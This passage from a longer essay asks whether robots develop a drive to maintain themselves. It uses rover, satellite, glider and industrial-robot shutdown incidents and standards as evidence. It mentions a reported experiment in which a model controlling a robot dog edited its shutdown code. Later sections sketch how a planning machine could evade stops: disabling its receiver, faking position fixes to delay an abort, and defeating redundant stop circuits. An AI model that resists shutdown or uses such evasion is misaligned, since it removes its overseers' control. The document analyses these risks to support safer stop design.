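On 21 January 2004, its eighteenth sol, Spirit stopped sending usable data. It took the team several days to work out that the computer was restarting over and over. Reeves and Neilson trace the fault through four steps:

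1. Whenever the computer started, it built an index in its working memory of the files in its flash memory, which stores data without power. The index kept entries for deleted files, so deleting files did not make it smaller.
2. A wrong setting let the index take up all the free working memory. When it needed still more, a second wrong setting suspended the program that was using the files, when it should have reported an error.
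3. A health monitor detected the suspended program and restarted the computer after a delay of 15 minutes or an hour.
4. The computer rebuilt the index, ran out of memory again, and the cycle repeated.

The same fault kept Spirit from shutting down. The suspended program held a lock on the file system, so no other program could use it. The shutdown routine had to wait for the file system to become idle before cutting the power. Because the program never released the lock and the routine had no time limit, the routine waited indefinitely.

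On Sol 20, the team ordered Spirit to shut down early so that its batteries could charge. Fifty minutes later they told it to send a short radio signal, which it could do only if it was still on. The signal arrived, so the shutdown had failed. That night the low battery triggered Spirit's own low-power response, which called the same shutdown routine and failed in the same way. Some time between 4:28 and 6:15 in the morning, the battery boards disconnected the batteries and the electronics went off.

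Spirit restarted when the sun came up, and its low-power response set up a radio session for 11:00. The team could tell from the time of that signal which response had run. They had also been sending a command to start the computer without using its flash files. The hardware could process this command without the software. It worked, and Spirit then shut down for 24 hours as instructed. The setting disappeared whenever the power went off, so the team had to resend the command each morning until they had cleared the memory. Normal science resumed on Sol 33. Reeves and Neilson think the mission might well have been lost without this command.

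Spirit stayed on after its operators ordered it to shut down. A strict reader could count this as shutdown resistance, which does not require a motive, like the laptop that delays shutting down to install updates. But staying on nearly destroyed the rover, so a drive to maintain itself would have favoured obeying the order.

The repairs made Spirit easier to turn off and more likely to survive. In April 2004, engineers sent both rovers new software that limited how long the shutdown routine would wait, and they set a hardware alarm clock to force the power off and on again if the routine still could not finish.

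Curiosity had a similar failure in 2013, described in *MSL Sol 200 Anomaly*, JPL's lessons from the incident. The rover's generator supplies only about 100 watts, so it draws on batteries for anything that needs more, and its computers always shut down before the batteries recharge. About six months after landing, errors in the flash memory left several programs hanging, and the main computer could not turn off. Watchdog timers, which restart the computer if they count down to zero, should have dealt with this, but something kept resetting them.

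The rover might have run out of power within three to six days. Controllers bypassed the software and switched to the backup computer within 16 hours of the first error message. Engineers later added another timer, which limited how long the computer could stay on.

These incidents concern sleep, which helps a rover survive and from which it is meant to wake. Switching a robot off for good does not help it survive. The failures of Spirit and Curiosity are therefore weak evidence about whether a robot that planned for its own future would accept a permanent stop. They do show that a robot can fail to shut down without wanting to stay on.

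### Opportunity's stuck heater

Opportunity's robotic arm had a faulty heater. A thermostat kept it off during the warmer day, but it ran through the night even when the arm did not need heat. By May 2004, with winter coming and dust building up on the solar panels, the heater was using about a third of the rover's solar electricity. JPL's *Mars Exploration Rover Mission Status* (2004) reports that Opportunity was active for only one or two hours on many days.

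The team's solution was a mode they called deep sleep. At night, they shut down the main electronics and disconnected the batteries from the main power circuit, which cut power to the stuck heater, according to SpaceDaily's *Deep Sleep Will Give Opportunity Endurance To Cruise Round Crater* (2004). Engineers expected the saving to give Opportunity several more hours of work a day.

Deep sleep also turned off a heater that the rover did need, one that protected an instrument for identifying minerals from a distance. A small disc of potassium bromide in the instrument would be ruined somewhere between −50°C and −60°C, and the team's model predicted that the temperature would fall to about −48°C. The team tried deep sleep once, on 6 May, then held off until the instrument had made its most important observations at a nearby crater. After that they accepted the risk. The scientist in charge of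 the instrument was worried but agreed.

This is the reasoning behind a maintenance subgoal. The team wanted charged batteries because exploration needed them, and they were willing to lose part of the rover if the rest could do more work. But people on Earth did this reasoning. Opportunity's thermostat could not detect that the arm heater was wasting energy, and the rover did not weigh its instrument against its batteries. It carried out the team's plan, which put part of its own body at risk.

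### The dust storm that ended Opportunity's mission

In 2018, a dust storm reduced Opportunity's power, and its team could not solve the problem. An orbiter detected the storm on 30 May. By 6 June the rover had so little power that it had to cut back to minimal operations, and its last signal arrived on 10 June. JPL's *Opportunity Hunkers Down During Dust Storm* (2018), a series of updates from the team, reports that the dust's opacity reached an estimated 10.8, compared with the usual level of about 0.5 at Opportunity's location. The rover had survived a severe storm in 2007, when the opacity was somewhere above 5.5.

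According to National Geographic, Opportunity's solar panels were producing 22 watt-hours per Martian day, less than 4% of normal. A single one-watt heater left on for a full Martian day would use about 25 watt-hours. The rover needed its heaters to protect its batteries from the cold, but running the heaters drained the batteries.

When Opportunity did not respond to a call on 12 June, the team assumed that its batteries had fallen below 24 volts and triggered the low-power response. In that state everything is off except the clock, which turns on the computer from time to time to check the power. If there is too little, the computer turns itself off again. Engineers expected that the rover could stay warm enough to survive, partly because the dust absorbs heat. They were waiting for the atmospheric opacity to fall below 2, when the solar panels could begin to recharge the batteries.

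The storm cleared, but the team never heard from Opportunity again. *The Mars Exploration Rovers Update* (Rayl, 2019) reports that by January 2019, they had been calling and listening for more than six and a half months.

A self-maintenance drive probably would not have helped Opportunity. The rover could not clear the sky, and it could not have driven out of the dust because the storm had spread around the planet. Curiosity kept working and measuring the same storm because engineers had given it a plutonium power source before launch, whereas Opportunity depended on sunlight.

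### What a rover does when nobody calls

During the long silence, engineers expected that Opportunity had entered two other fault modes. In one, the rover's clock no longer kept the correct time, so it would have to estimate the hour from clues such as an increase in sunlight. The other, which engineers call uploss, begins when a rover has gone so long without hearing from Earth that a timer runs out. The software then treats the silence as a sign that the rover's own radio equipment may be broken. According to JPL's *Six Things About Opportunity's Recovery Efforts* (2018), the rover checks its equipment and tries different ways to communicate.

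A rover can lose contact with Earth even when its equipment works. Astronomy's *Will we hear from Opportunity soon?* points out that a rover with the wrong time may miss its scheduled communications with Earth. Whether the cause is an equipment fault or the wrong time, the rover works through a list of possible ways to restore contact.

Of all the rovers' fault responses, the uploss response looks most like the pursuit of a goal, because the rover tries one method after another until it regains contact with the people who control it. A robot that wanted to avoid being switched off would have a reason to leave its radio broken. The rover's attempts to restore contact instead resemble the repairs that Soares and colleagues expect of a corrigible machine.

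The resemblance is only in the rover's behavior. Engineers wrote the response to rescue a rover with a faulty radio, and the same radio link happens to carry orders to stop. The rover does not prefer to be correctable. Even so, the response shows that a robot can keep its operators' means of control working without understanding why that matters, if someone has thought to program it to.

### Why 116 of Curiosity's drives stopped early

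Breakdowns are rare, so the best evidence about routine self-protection comes from ordinary driving. In its first seven years, Curiosity completed 622 of the 738 drives it attempted, and it covered 91.7% of the total distance planned. Rankin and colleagues found that 63 of the 116 incomplete drives ended because of driving-related faults. The other 53 had other causes, such as an unstowed arm or an instrument still in use.

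Some of these stops had little to do with danger. The team had predicted 29 of them, and 26 of those occurred when the drive reached a time limit that left room for other work, such as taking pictures before a scheduled transmission. The team relied on this limit to end the drive when they wanted the rover to go as far as it could in the time available.

While driving, Curiosity checks eight times a second whether it is within its safety limits. These include how far it may tilt and how much its wheels may slip. The usual slip limit is 60% for a single reading, or 40% for two in a row. People set the limits for each drive after studying pictures of the ground ahead. If their simulation shows the suspension bending further than usual, they raise the suspension limit to just above the angle they expect.

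Curiosity can be very cautious within its limits. On sol 1828 it found the ground ahead too steep and stopped 5.7 centimetres short of its goal. On sol 677 it turned sharply to avoid a ridge, ended up too close to the ridge to find a safe path, and stopped with nearly 37 metres to go.

After most faults, Curiosity does not carry out any further order to drive until the team has cleared the error. In a sense, the rover disobeys people to protect itself, but only by staying still. A robot that stops when something seems wrong and stays stopped is much easier to control than one that keeps going, and people can always overrule the stop. The team cleared 81% of the errors within a sol or two, and the longest delay was 12 sols.

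People can also remove a protection altogether. After short circuits in Curiosity's generator had prevented five drives, the team changed one setting for the driving and steering motors to "ignore" on sol 1309. Later shorts did not prevent the rover from driving. Curiosity's software had no goal that would lead it to keep the old setting.

The team also noticed the damage to Curiosity's wheels and tried to learn a gentler way to drive, which a robot with a self-maintenance drive might have done itself. Tests on Earth suggested that driving backwards would put less force on the wheels, so from sol 546 the team had the rover drive backwards more often. The wheels kept wearing at the same rate because the rover had to turn around more, and the team largely gave up the practice on sol 671. They later sent software that adjusts the speed of each wheel to the terrain.

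The earlier rovers depended on people in the same way. *Anomaly Recovery and the Mars Exploration Rovers* explains that mission planners intended Spirit and Opportunity to drive every day, so they expected the rovers to run into ground that the day's commands could not handle. The operations team would then plan a different drive for the next day.

### Perseverance plans its own day

Perseverance makes many more choices for itself than Spirit and Opportunity did. By October 2026 it had used its self-driving system for more than 90% of its distance, compared with about 5% for the two earlier rovers, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). On 11 October its total reached 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's record. It had taken five and a half years to go as far as Opportunity did in almost 15.

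Choosing a path around rocks is part of the rover's task, but its onboard planner is more relevant here because it also schedules when the rover heats itself, wakes and shuts down. On earlier rovers, people fixed these times and the times for work in advance, adding spare time in case something ran late. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes how Perseverance can now set them itself. People send a file of the activities they want and the constraints on each. The planner then makes a schedule, and changes it if the temperature or battery level is not as expected, or if an activity fails or finishes early. Engineers put it in control in October 2023.

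Suppose the team asks for a picture between 10:00 and 14:00, and the motors that point the camera must be warm first. The planner chooses a start time, turns on the heater beforehand, and makes sure the rover is awake. If an earlier activity takes too long, the planner moves the picture and the heating together. If it drops the picture, that reason for heating the motors disappears. This comes close to a maintenance subgoal, because the rover warms part of its body to complete a task.

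Hazelrig and colleagues say that nine times out of ten, the planner schedules an activity to start as early as its constraints allow, even if a later start would use less energy. They also describe optional activities, which the rover carries out only if it has enough energy left. These ran quite often because the team's forecasts on Earth were conservative. A robot with a drive to preserve itself might save the extra charge for an emergency, but Perseverance often uses it for more science, as its designers intended.

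Curiosity also uses energy more efficiently now that its plutonium has decayed and its generator produces less power. JPL announced in 2025 that the rover could go to sleep early if it finished its work ahead of schedule, and could do some jobs at the same time, such as driving while sending data to an orbiter. As with Perseverance's planner, turning off is an ordinary way to save energy for later work. Curiosity was in its fifteenth year on Mars when Free wrote about its activities in November 2026 (*Curiosity Blog, Sols 5056-5062*, 2026).

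Perseverance also had a serious fault that autumn. On 30 October, its main computer stopped receiving a regular signal from the radio that the rover uses to send large amounts of data through orbiters, and fault protection put the rover into safe mode. In *Mars Guy Reports on Curiosity’s Desert Roses, Perseverance Communications Issues*, David (2026) reports that the backup radio was producing only about half its expected power, and that engineers turned both radios off until they could find out why. That left the rover with a much slower direct link to Earth.

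Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that the team hoped to resume science by the end of November. New pictures from the science cameras had begun to appear by 7 December, but David (2026) could not yet say in *Perseverance Mars Rover* whether the radio was fixed.

Despite its autonomy, Perseverance handled the fault much as an older rover would have, by stopping work and waiting while people investigated. They then turned off the equipment it relied on most to send its results to Earth, and there is no report that it did anything to prevent this.

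### Did more autonomy bring a drive with it?

Between 2004 and 2026, engineers gave rovers more control over where to drive, when to heat their parts and when to turn off. The rovers went from having maintenance functions to having something like maintenance subgoals. A rover with a self-maintenance drive would have to behave in ways that kept it going but that neither its current task nor its programmed responses could explain. The engineers report no such behaviour in their accounts of these incidents.

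Someone who argues that robots develop a drive to maintain themselves could cite safe mode as evidence. An earlier section proposed testing for this drive by taking away a robot's task and seeing whether it stops trying to preserve itself. A rover in safe mode has lost its task but still keeps itself warm and powered, so by that test alone, every rover has the drive.

The test works for a robot that plans its own upkeep, but a thermostat would also pass, because it keeps working when there is nothing to do. To tell a drive from a thermostat, we also need to see what the robot does when its usual methods fail. The robot lawnmower with a drive looked for somewhere else to charge after its owner unplugged the dock. When Spirit's shutdown routine failed, its low-power response called the same routine again, and a separate circuit that engineers had added as a backup saved its batteries. Even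 the uploss response only goes through a list that somebody wrote.

A better defence is that the people who control the rovers have the drive, and perhaps a robot can do without one only because its controllers have it. The teams at JPL wanted their rovers to survive, whatever the rovers were doing that week. They monitored the rovers for years, invented new ways to save power, and kept trying to contact Opportunity for months after it went silent.

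The STRANDS Project uses a strict measure that ends a robot's run when it needs expert help it did not request. By that measure, Spirit's first run lasted 18 sols and Curiosity's about 200. The rovers went years without hands-on care, but they still needed care from a distance.

Still, anyone who makes this defence has to give up the original claim. If a team on another planet can supply the motive, the physical world does not force the robot to have one, and four rovers have lasted for years without it. A narrower claim remains, about robots that work for years with no help at all, even by radio. The rovers can't be used to test that claim, because people were always ready to step in. The closest case is when Spirit and Opportunity stopped responding, and neither recovered.

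The rovers are also poor evidence about robots that learn. Engineers chose all their fault responses and replaced any that proved inadequate. None of the four rovers could learn by trial and error that staying charged was useful, or apply that lesson to other tasks. Perseverance's planner schedules activities that people have chosen, usually for the next sol or so. A robot that chose its own activities over several years would have more reason to plan for its survival, and more ways to do it, than any rover so far.

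## How spacecraft, ocean gliders and industrial robots are made to stop

Cassini, a NASA spacecraft that spent 13 years orbiting Saturn, flew into the planet's atmosphere on 15 September 2017, as its controllers had ordered. It is a better guide than Mars rovers to how a machine behaves when stopping will destroy it, because the rovers shut down at night so that they can start again in the morning.

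Cassini was in good condition when its mission ended. *Mission Summary of Cassini Spacecraft Guidance and Control Hardware Health and Performance* (Stupik, 2018) reports that no thruster had used more than 45% of its rated limits. But the propellant was running out, and planetary protection rules, which aim to keep Earth microbes off other worlds, required the team to end the mission.

At the end of its mission, Cassini transmitted readings from eight instruments as it fell into Saturn, so it had to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. According to JPL's *Reconstructing Cassini's Plunge into Saturn* (2017), the spacecraft could turn freely within a range of about 0.1 degrees, and a thruster fired to turn it back whenever it reached the edge of that range. About 1,900 kilometres above the cloud tops, thin gas began to push on an 11-metre boom and turn the spacecraft, so the thrusters fired longer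 and more often. They kept the antenna pointed at Earth for 91 seconds, running at full capacity for about the last 20, until Cassini tipped over.

The thrusters were correcting the direction of the antenna, as they had in the quiet hour before, although JPL calls this a "battle with Saturn". This maintenance function worked until the end of a flight meant to destroy the spacecraft.

Those last minutes are only modest evidence against a self-maintenance drive, because Cassini's thrusters could no longer have kept it out of Saturn after it flew past the moon Titan in April 2017 (Smithsonian Magazine, *How Scientists Engineered Cassini's Final Demise*). It is more telling that Cassini carried out that flyby. But even that reveals little about a robot that can foresee its own destruction, because Cassini was working through lists of commands, the last of which it had received months before (NASA,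 *Cassini Significant Events 9/13/17*, 2017).

### The satellite that kept broadcasting

Galaxy 15, a television satellite, had the opposite problem. It was in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same spot on Earth. On 5 April 2010 it stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, but kept relaying signals. It also began to drift towards other satellites that used the same frequencies. Weeden (2011), in *A Summary of the Galaxy 15 Incident*, compares it to an open microphone because it could rebroadcast any signal it picked up in its frequency band.

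Intelsat officials told SpaceNews that an electrostatic discharge, a spark from built-up charge, had disrupted the software in the satellite's command equipment. They ruled out solar activity as the cause. However, Denig, Green and colleagues (2010) found in *Space Weather Conditions at the Time of the Galaxy 15 Spacecraft Anomaly* that a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field had begun 48 minutes before the anomaly. Such disturbances can charge a satellite's surface, so this one may have led to the spark.

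The fault did not affect the systems that powered the satellite and kept it facing the right way. Spinning wheels kept its solar panels pointed at the Sun, and the panels powered the wheels, all without commands from the ground. The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010) reports that Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to try to make the satellite move or turn off its broadcasting equipment. When these failed, Intelsat tried to overload the power system with a stronger signal, but that failed too.

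That left the wheels, which absorb small pushes, such as the pressure of sunlight on the panels, by changing speed until they reach their limit and can't hold the satellite steady. According to *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* (Clark, 2010), engineers expected this to happen by August, but it took until mid-December. *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability* (Physics Today, 2010) attributed the delay to Galaxy 15 having "taken advantage of" time in the Earth's shadow. The satellite's orbit, not an effort to prolong its life, took it into the shadow, where sunlight presumably stopped pushing on its panels.

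Once Galaxy 15's panels no longer faced the Sun, its battery ran down. The command unit reset on 23 December, and operators could soon command the satellite again, which they had been unable to do while it kept its battery charged.

By then it had drifted past 15 other satellites. Their operators had moved satellites and rerouted signals to avoid interference, and on 6 December a US weather service briefly lost a data feed. Intelsat also had to keep asking for permission to break the rules about staying in position. PanAmSat, an Intelsat company, asked the US communications regulator for another 30 days in its *Request for Further Extension of Special Temporary Authority for Galaxy 15* (2010), which cited five earlier permissions.

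For 262 days, operators' commands had no effect on Galaxy 15. The satellite did not act to prevent a stop, so this was not shutdown resistance in that sense.

### Making silence a reason to stop

Engineers then added software features to the satellite, including a timer that would turn off its broadcasting equipment if certain commands from the ground did not arrive for 21 days. With a working timer of this kind in 2010, Galaxy 15 would have stopped broadcasting on 26 April, about four weeks before it reached the first neighbouring satellite.

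In August 2022, Intelsat lost control of the same satellite. Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports that both of its command-handling units had probably locked up. The first fault came on 10 August. Intelsat regained control on 14 August and lost it again the next day. According to a filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022), the timer would turn off the broadcasting equipment unless a command got through by 31 August, 21 days after the first fault.

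Via Satellite (2022) reported that Intelsat's engineers had shut the equipment down, but Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022) attributes the shutdown to the timer. The filing supports Seradata's account because it gave the date in advance. Either way, the satellite stopped broadcasting but kept drifting towards other satellites' positions, because turning off the transmitter didn't change its orbit.

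The Radio Regulations, an international treaty administered by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), require satellites to have devices that ensure "immediate cessation of their radio emissions by telecommand" when the rules call for it, according to ITU's *Space services*. In a 2003 letter to member states, *Cessation of emissions*, the ITU warned that designers might not be including these devices systematically.

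The treaty does not define "immediate". IARU's *Controlling Space Station Transmitters* (2010), guidance from the International Amateur Radio Union, suggests a few minutes at most if a satellite is interfering with a service that protects life, and a few hours in other cases. It also explains how to build the off switch:

- The satellite should have a separate receiver for the command, which works even while the satellite is transmitting.
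- The command should work without the main computer.
- Once the transmitter is off, only another command from the ground should turn it back on. It should not restart just because power returns after the satellite has passed through the Earth's shadow.

IARU recommends a timer only for certain small satellites in low orbits that have no room for a separate receiver, and warns that a timer may not satisfy the treaty. US rules are more flexible. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cessation of emissions* lists battery life, timers and ground commands as ways to ensure that a satellite stops transmitting. Galaxy 15's battery did stop its transmissions in 2010, but not immediately.

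A command can stop a machine within minutes, but only if the machine receives it. A timer that stops the machine after a set period without contact is slower, but it works even when the receiver is broken. It also addresses a problem from the theory of shutdown, in which a robot switches off its radio to avoid receiving a request to stop. With such a timer, the robot could keep running only until the timer ran out.

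But a timer also stops a healthy machine whose operators have merely lost touch with it. The Mars rovers instead respond to a long silence by trying other ways to reach Earth. That makes sense for a rover, which disrupts nothing else by continuing to run, but a timer is more necessary on a satellite that interferes with its neighbours' signals.

### How an underwater glider gives up its mission

Radio barely penetrates seawater, so an operator can't order an underwater glider to stop while it is diving. Rules stored on board determine when it abandons a dive. Instead of a propeller, the glider has a pump that makes it slightly denser than the surrounding water so that it sinks, then slightly less dense so that it rises. Its wings turn some of this movement into forward motion. It surfaces from time to time to find its position and exchange data.

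The manual for the Slocum glider, by its maker Teledyne Webb Research, describes three kinds of abort:

1. In a synchronous abort, the software drops the mission but still controls the motors that bring the glider to the surface. The causes include low voltage, too great a depth, and a mission that has run too long.
2. In an out-of-band abort, the glider treats its higher-level software as unreliable and uses only the basic programs that operate each device. Only a person can end this abort, even after the glider has surfaced.
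3. In a hardware abort, a timer on a circuit board runs out and the glider drops a weight, even if the main computer has failed. The timer restarts whenever the glider gets a satellite position fix or someone types a command, since either means that it is at the surface.

The weight is 470 grams of lead. To release it, the glider passes a current through a wire, which corrodes in about 15 minutes in salt water. The circuit also turns on a satellite beacon so that people can find the glider. The manual gives the hardware timer's length as 18 hours in one place and either 2 or 16 hours in another. In the manual's sample mission, the software aborts if nothing has restarted the timer for 7,000 seconds, or just under two hours, so it can try to bring the glider up without dropping the weight even with the shortest hardware setting.

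Dropping the weight saves the glider but ends its work, because it is then too light to dive. The software therefore keeps the weight if it can. During an abort logged by Rutgers (2023), the software on a glider called Electa kept the weight after finding that the glider was shallower than its working limit of 360 metres. The log listed 400 metres as the depth at which the hull might be crushed.

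NOAA Fisheries' *So Much for Boring* (2025) describes another glider, whose oil pump stopped about 240 metres down in the sea off Antarctica in January 2025. The glider restarted the pump, surfaced and reported the fault. Its operator had seen such errors before, so she restarted the mission and went to bed. Five hours later the pump failed again at about the same depth and did not restart. The glider sank past 1,005 metres, dropped its weight and floated up. A tour ship collected it 12 hours after the abort.

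Surfacing both protects a glider and returns it to its operators' control, so an abort alone can't show which takes priority. The restart is more informative, since the glider had just surfaced because of a faulty pump and dived again with the same pump on the operator's command. SWFSC, a US fisheries research centre, instructs users of a different glider to make sure the cause of an abort is not serious before ordering it to continue. Users need to check because the glider will carry out the order.

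### Emergency stops for machines near people

A factory robot usually works close enough to people that someone can press a stop button. The international standard for emergency stops, ISO 13850, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to override everything else the machine is doing. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Someone has to restart it deliberately, much as IARU recommends for transmitters.

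A second standard, IEC 60204-1, covers machines' electrical equipment and sorts stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest, then cuts it. A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest but leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

Cutting the power at once is not always the safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade can keep spinning for some time without power, whereas its motor might brake it in seconds. A machine like this needs working electronics and a reliable power supply to stop safely, so some of its upkeep is for keeping it able to stop.

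Emergency buttons are less useful on a machine that works alone in a field or a mine. The EU's new Machinery Regulation deals with this by requiring autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to have a supervisory function. This lets a person remotely receive information and warnings from the machine, stop or start it, and move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The regulation also requires machines whose control systems learn or change their own behaviour to stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times.

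These rules will apply to manufacturers from 20 January 2027, when the regulation replaces the EU's existing Machinery Directive, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the regulation will also contain the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which would otherwise have applied through the EU's AI Act, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026).

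None of these rules depends on why a machine might fail to stop. A supervisor who can't stop a runaway tractor is in the same danger whether its radio is broken or its software gives ploughing priority over stopping. But whoever has to prevent another failure needs to know the cause.

### Three reasons a machine might not stop

| Why the machine keeps going | Example | A likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
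| It receives the order but can't carry it out | Spirit, whose shutdown routine waited for a program that had hung | A backup that cuts the power |
| The order does not get through | Galaxy 15 in 2010 | A separate receiver, or a timer |
| It could stop but acts to prevent it | The robot dog in Palisade Research's experiment | Different training or instructions, and a stop it can't alter |

At first, all three look the same to the operator, who sends a stop command and sees the machine carry on. Further commands can help tell them apart. Spirit still sent a signal when its team requested one, so commands were getting through. Galaxy 15 did not respond to commands to move or to turn off. Moving would have kept it in its proper position and in service, so a satellite that resisted only being switched off should have obeyed the commands to move. It also accepted commands again after a reset,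 although nobody had given it different goals.

To show that a machine was unwilling to stop, investigators need to establish that it detected the order, that it could have complied, and that it did something it would not otherwise have done. The Palisade researchers could check this because they had set up the test and could see what the model did. Reports on satellites and gliders rarely include such checks because these machines had no means of planning around a stop.

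For the same reason, the reports can't reassure us much about machines that do have the means to resist being stopped. We would expect to find no mention of unwillingness in them whether or not capable planners tend to resist. An investigation also begins when people notice that something has gone wrong, and a planner might act long before that, for instance by choosing work in places where its operators can't reach it. It might also disable its receiver, which investigators could mistake for an electrical fault.

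Backups would also be less reliable than they appear. If a robot has two stop circuits that each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both will fail together only once in a million attempts. But one event can disable two units at once, as probably happened to Galaxy 15 in 2022. Software that had a reason to avoid being stopped, and had access to both circuits, could disable them both at any time. Similarly, a glider's hardware timer restarts when the glider gets a position fix, so software that could fake a fix could put off the abort indefinitely.

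The best protection in the existing rules is to keep the stop separate from the computer that runs the machine, which engineers adopted to guard against ordinary faults. Palisade's robot dog could interfere with its shutdown because the model controlling it could edit the shutdown code. If the button had cut power to the motors directly, editing the code would not have prevented the shutdown, although the dog could still have walked away from the person trying to press the button.

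## Control methods and field trials for robots that outlast one battery charge

A robot that patrols a site for months has to recharge hundreds of times. With a planner, it could calculate that charging is worth the time, as the warehouse robot did. Control engineers have a method that requires less of the robot, which is to leave the task unchanged and add a minimum charge that the battery must stay above.

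Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, let one program supply the movement that the task calls for at each instant. That program need not know anything about batteries. A controller then chooses the robot's actual movement:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − û‖², subject to E_min ≤ E ≤ E_chg

Here û is the movement the task calls for, u is the movement the robot makes, and E is the energy in its battery. E_chg is a full charge, and E_min is a reserve, set above zero because draining a battery too far damages it. Minimising the squared difference between u and û keeps the robot as close to its task as the limits allow. With plenty of charge, u equals û.

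### How the limit bends the robot's path

A robot that waits until its battery reaches the reserve may be too far from the charger to get back. A control barrier function deals with this by measuring how much room the robot has left. Its value, h, is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. In plain words, the robot may use up its margin quickly while it has plenty, but more slowly as the margin shrinks, and not at all once it is gone. A driver would follow the same kind of rule by approaching a wall at a speed proportional to the distance left.

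*Control Barrier Functions* traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s, which concerns only how a system behaves at the edge of its safe set. Some later methods never let the safety margin shrink, which is safe but would prevent a battery-powered robot from ever leaving its charger.

Suppose a robot has a 10% reserve and a top speed of one metre per second, and uses 2% of its charge per metre. Like Notomista and Egerstedt, we can be cautious and assume that the battery always drains as fast as it would at full power, here 2% per second. At a distance of d metres from the charger, the margin is

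h = E − 10 − 2d

At 25 metres, the trip home takes 50% of the charge, so the robot must hold at least 60%.

Now let α(h) be 0.1h. The robot uses two points of charge each second, and each metre farther from the charger adds two points to the charge it needs to return. The rule therefore limits the robot's speed away from the charger to 0.05h − 1 metres per second, and a negative limit means that it must move toward the charger. Suppose the task requires the robot to move away from the charger at 0.6 metres per second and at right angles to that at 0.8. The table shows what the controller does 25 metres from the charger with different amounts of charge.

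| Charge | Margin h | Speed away from or towards the charger | Speed across |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.6 m/s away | 0.8 m/s |
| 80% | 20 | 0 | 0.8 m/s |
| 70% | 10 | 0.5 m/s towards | 0.8 m/s |
| 60% | 0 | 1 m/s towards | 0 |

At 80% charge, the robot starts to circle the charger, and at 70% it curves inwards. At 60% it drives straight to it at top speed and arrives with 10% left.

The example assumes a straight route home. In *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023) instead measure the energy needed along the route a path planner finds, and they tested this on a real rover. If a wall makes the route 35 metres long, the robot in the example needs 80% charge. But they assume that obstacles don't move. If shutting a door lengthened the route from 25 metres to 40 when the robot had 70% left, it would run out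 of charge five metres short of the charger.

A robot that obeyed only the energy limits might leave the charger with its battery partly full and soon have to return. Notomista and Egerstedt add a softer requirement that the robot finish charging once it starts. In a simulation of a robot exploring an area, this reduced visits to the charger and time away from the task.

They also point out that choosing each movement from moment to moment "prevents the robots from planning their charging strategy". The controller is therefore a maintenance function, though someone watching the robot head back to its charger might think it was planning ahead.

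### Why Egerstedt puts survival before performance

In UCI Podcast's *Taking It Easy* (2021), Egerstedt gives the example of a self-driving car that has to reach a stop sign as quickly as possible. The optimal plan is to accelerate hard and brake at the last second, but a small mistake would leave the car in the middle of the intersection. Egerstedt argues that for a robot on its own for months, avoiding catastrophe matters much more than being optimal.

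The aim is what Egerstedt calls survivability, which means staying out of any situation from which recovery is not guaranteed. This is stricter than not having failed yet. In the example above, a robot with 40% charge left at 25 metres is still running but can no longer get home.

Notomista and Egerstedt (2018) argue in *Constraint-Driven Coordinated Control of Multi-Robot Systems* that a designer who gives a robot a combined score for work done and energy kept must weight the two carefully, or the robot might sacrifice its survival for a short-term gain. Optimal plans also depend on an accurate model of the world, which is likely to become wrong during a long deployment. Notomista and Egerstedt therefore propose robots "programmed to do nothing, subject to task and survivability constraints". When the two constraints conflict, the robot can relax the task constraint but not the survivability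 constraint.

A drawback is that a strict temperature limit would have kept the inspection robot out of the fire, no matter how important it was to close the gas valve.

Notomista and Egerstedt tested their battery controller on the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. Seven small wheeled robots spread out to watch an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one edge. All seven batteries stayed within their limits, though the robots covered the area less well when some had to charge. The trial shows that the method works on real batteries when the controller knows where the chargers are. A small test area can't show how well the method would work when robots encounter mud or closed doors.

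SlothBot applied the approach outdoors. Georgia Tech's *‘SlothBot in the Garden’ Demonstrates Hyper-Efficient Conservation Robot* describes a solar-powered robot, about three feet long, that hung from a 100-foot cable between two trees in the Atlanta Botanical Garden. It measured temperature and carbon dioxide, moved only when necessary, and looked for sunlight when its batteries ran low. As of June 2020, its engineers planned to test it there for several months.

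Egerstedt recalls squirrels sitting on SlothBot and a hawk that kept checking on it before losing interest. COVID interrupted the team's preparations to send the robot to Ecuador to find out what pollinates a particular orchid. Neither account gives SlothBot's total running time or number of breakdowns, so it is better evidence of how to design a robot for endurance than of how long such a robot lasts. Much of its safety came from the cable, which kept it clear of the rocks and mud that can stop a wheeled robot.

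### Robots among doors, carpets and decorators

Indoor robots that recharge themselves can still fail for other reasons. The robots in *The STRANDS Project* ran for up to 12 hours on a charge and docked by themselves. Their software scheduled charging as a task, like patrols and database backups. They travelled 116 kilometres over a combined 104 days in four deployments, doing security work in offices and helping at a care home.

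The longest run lasted 28 days and ended when the robot's motors stopped responding to commands. Even in that deployment, the robot spent only 51% of its permitted working time on tasks, compared with 18% in the previous year's security deployment.

Navigation often mattered more than the battery, because a robot that got stuck might not reach its charger. When something pressed a robot's bumper, a hardware cut-off stopped it from driving, and it had to ask people to push it clear. In 2015 the robots recorded 325 such recovery attempts, and 177 succeeded. When they got stuck on carpet, they tried running their motors faster, which worked in 16 of 263 attempts.

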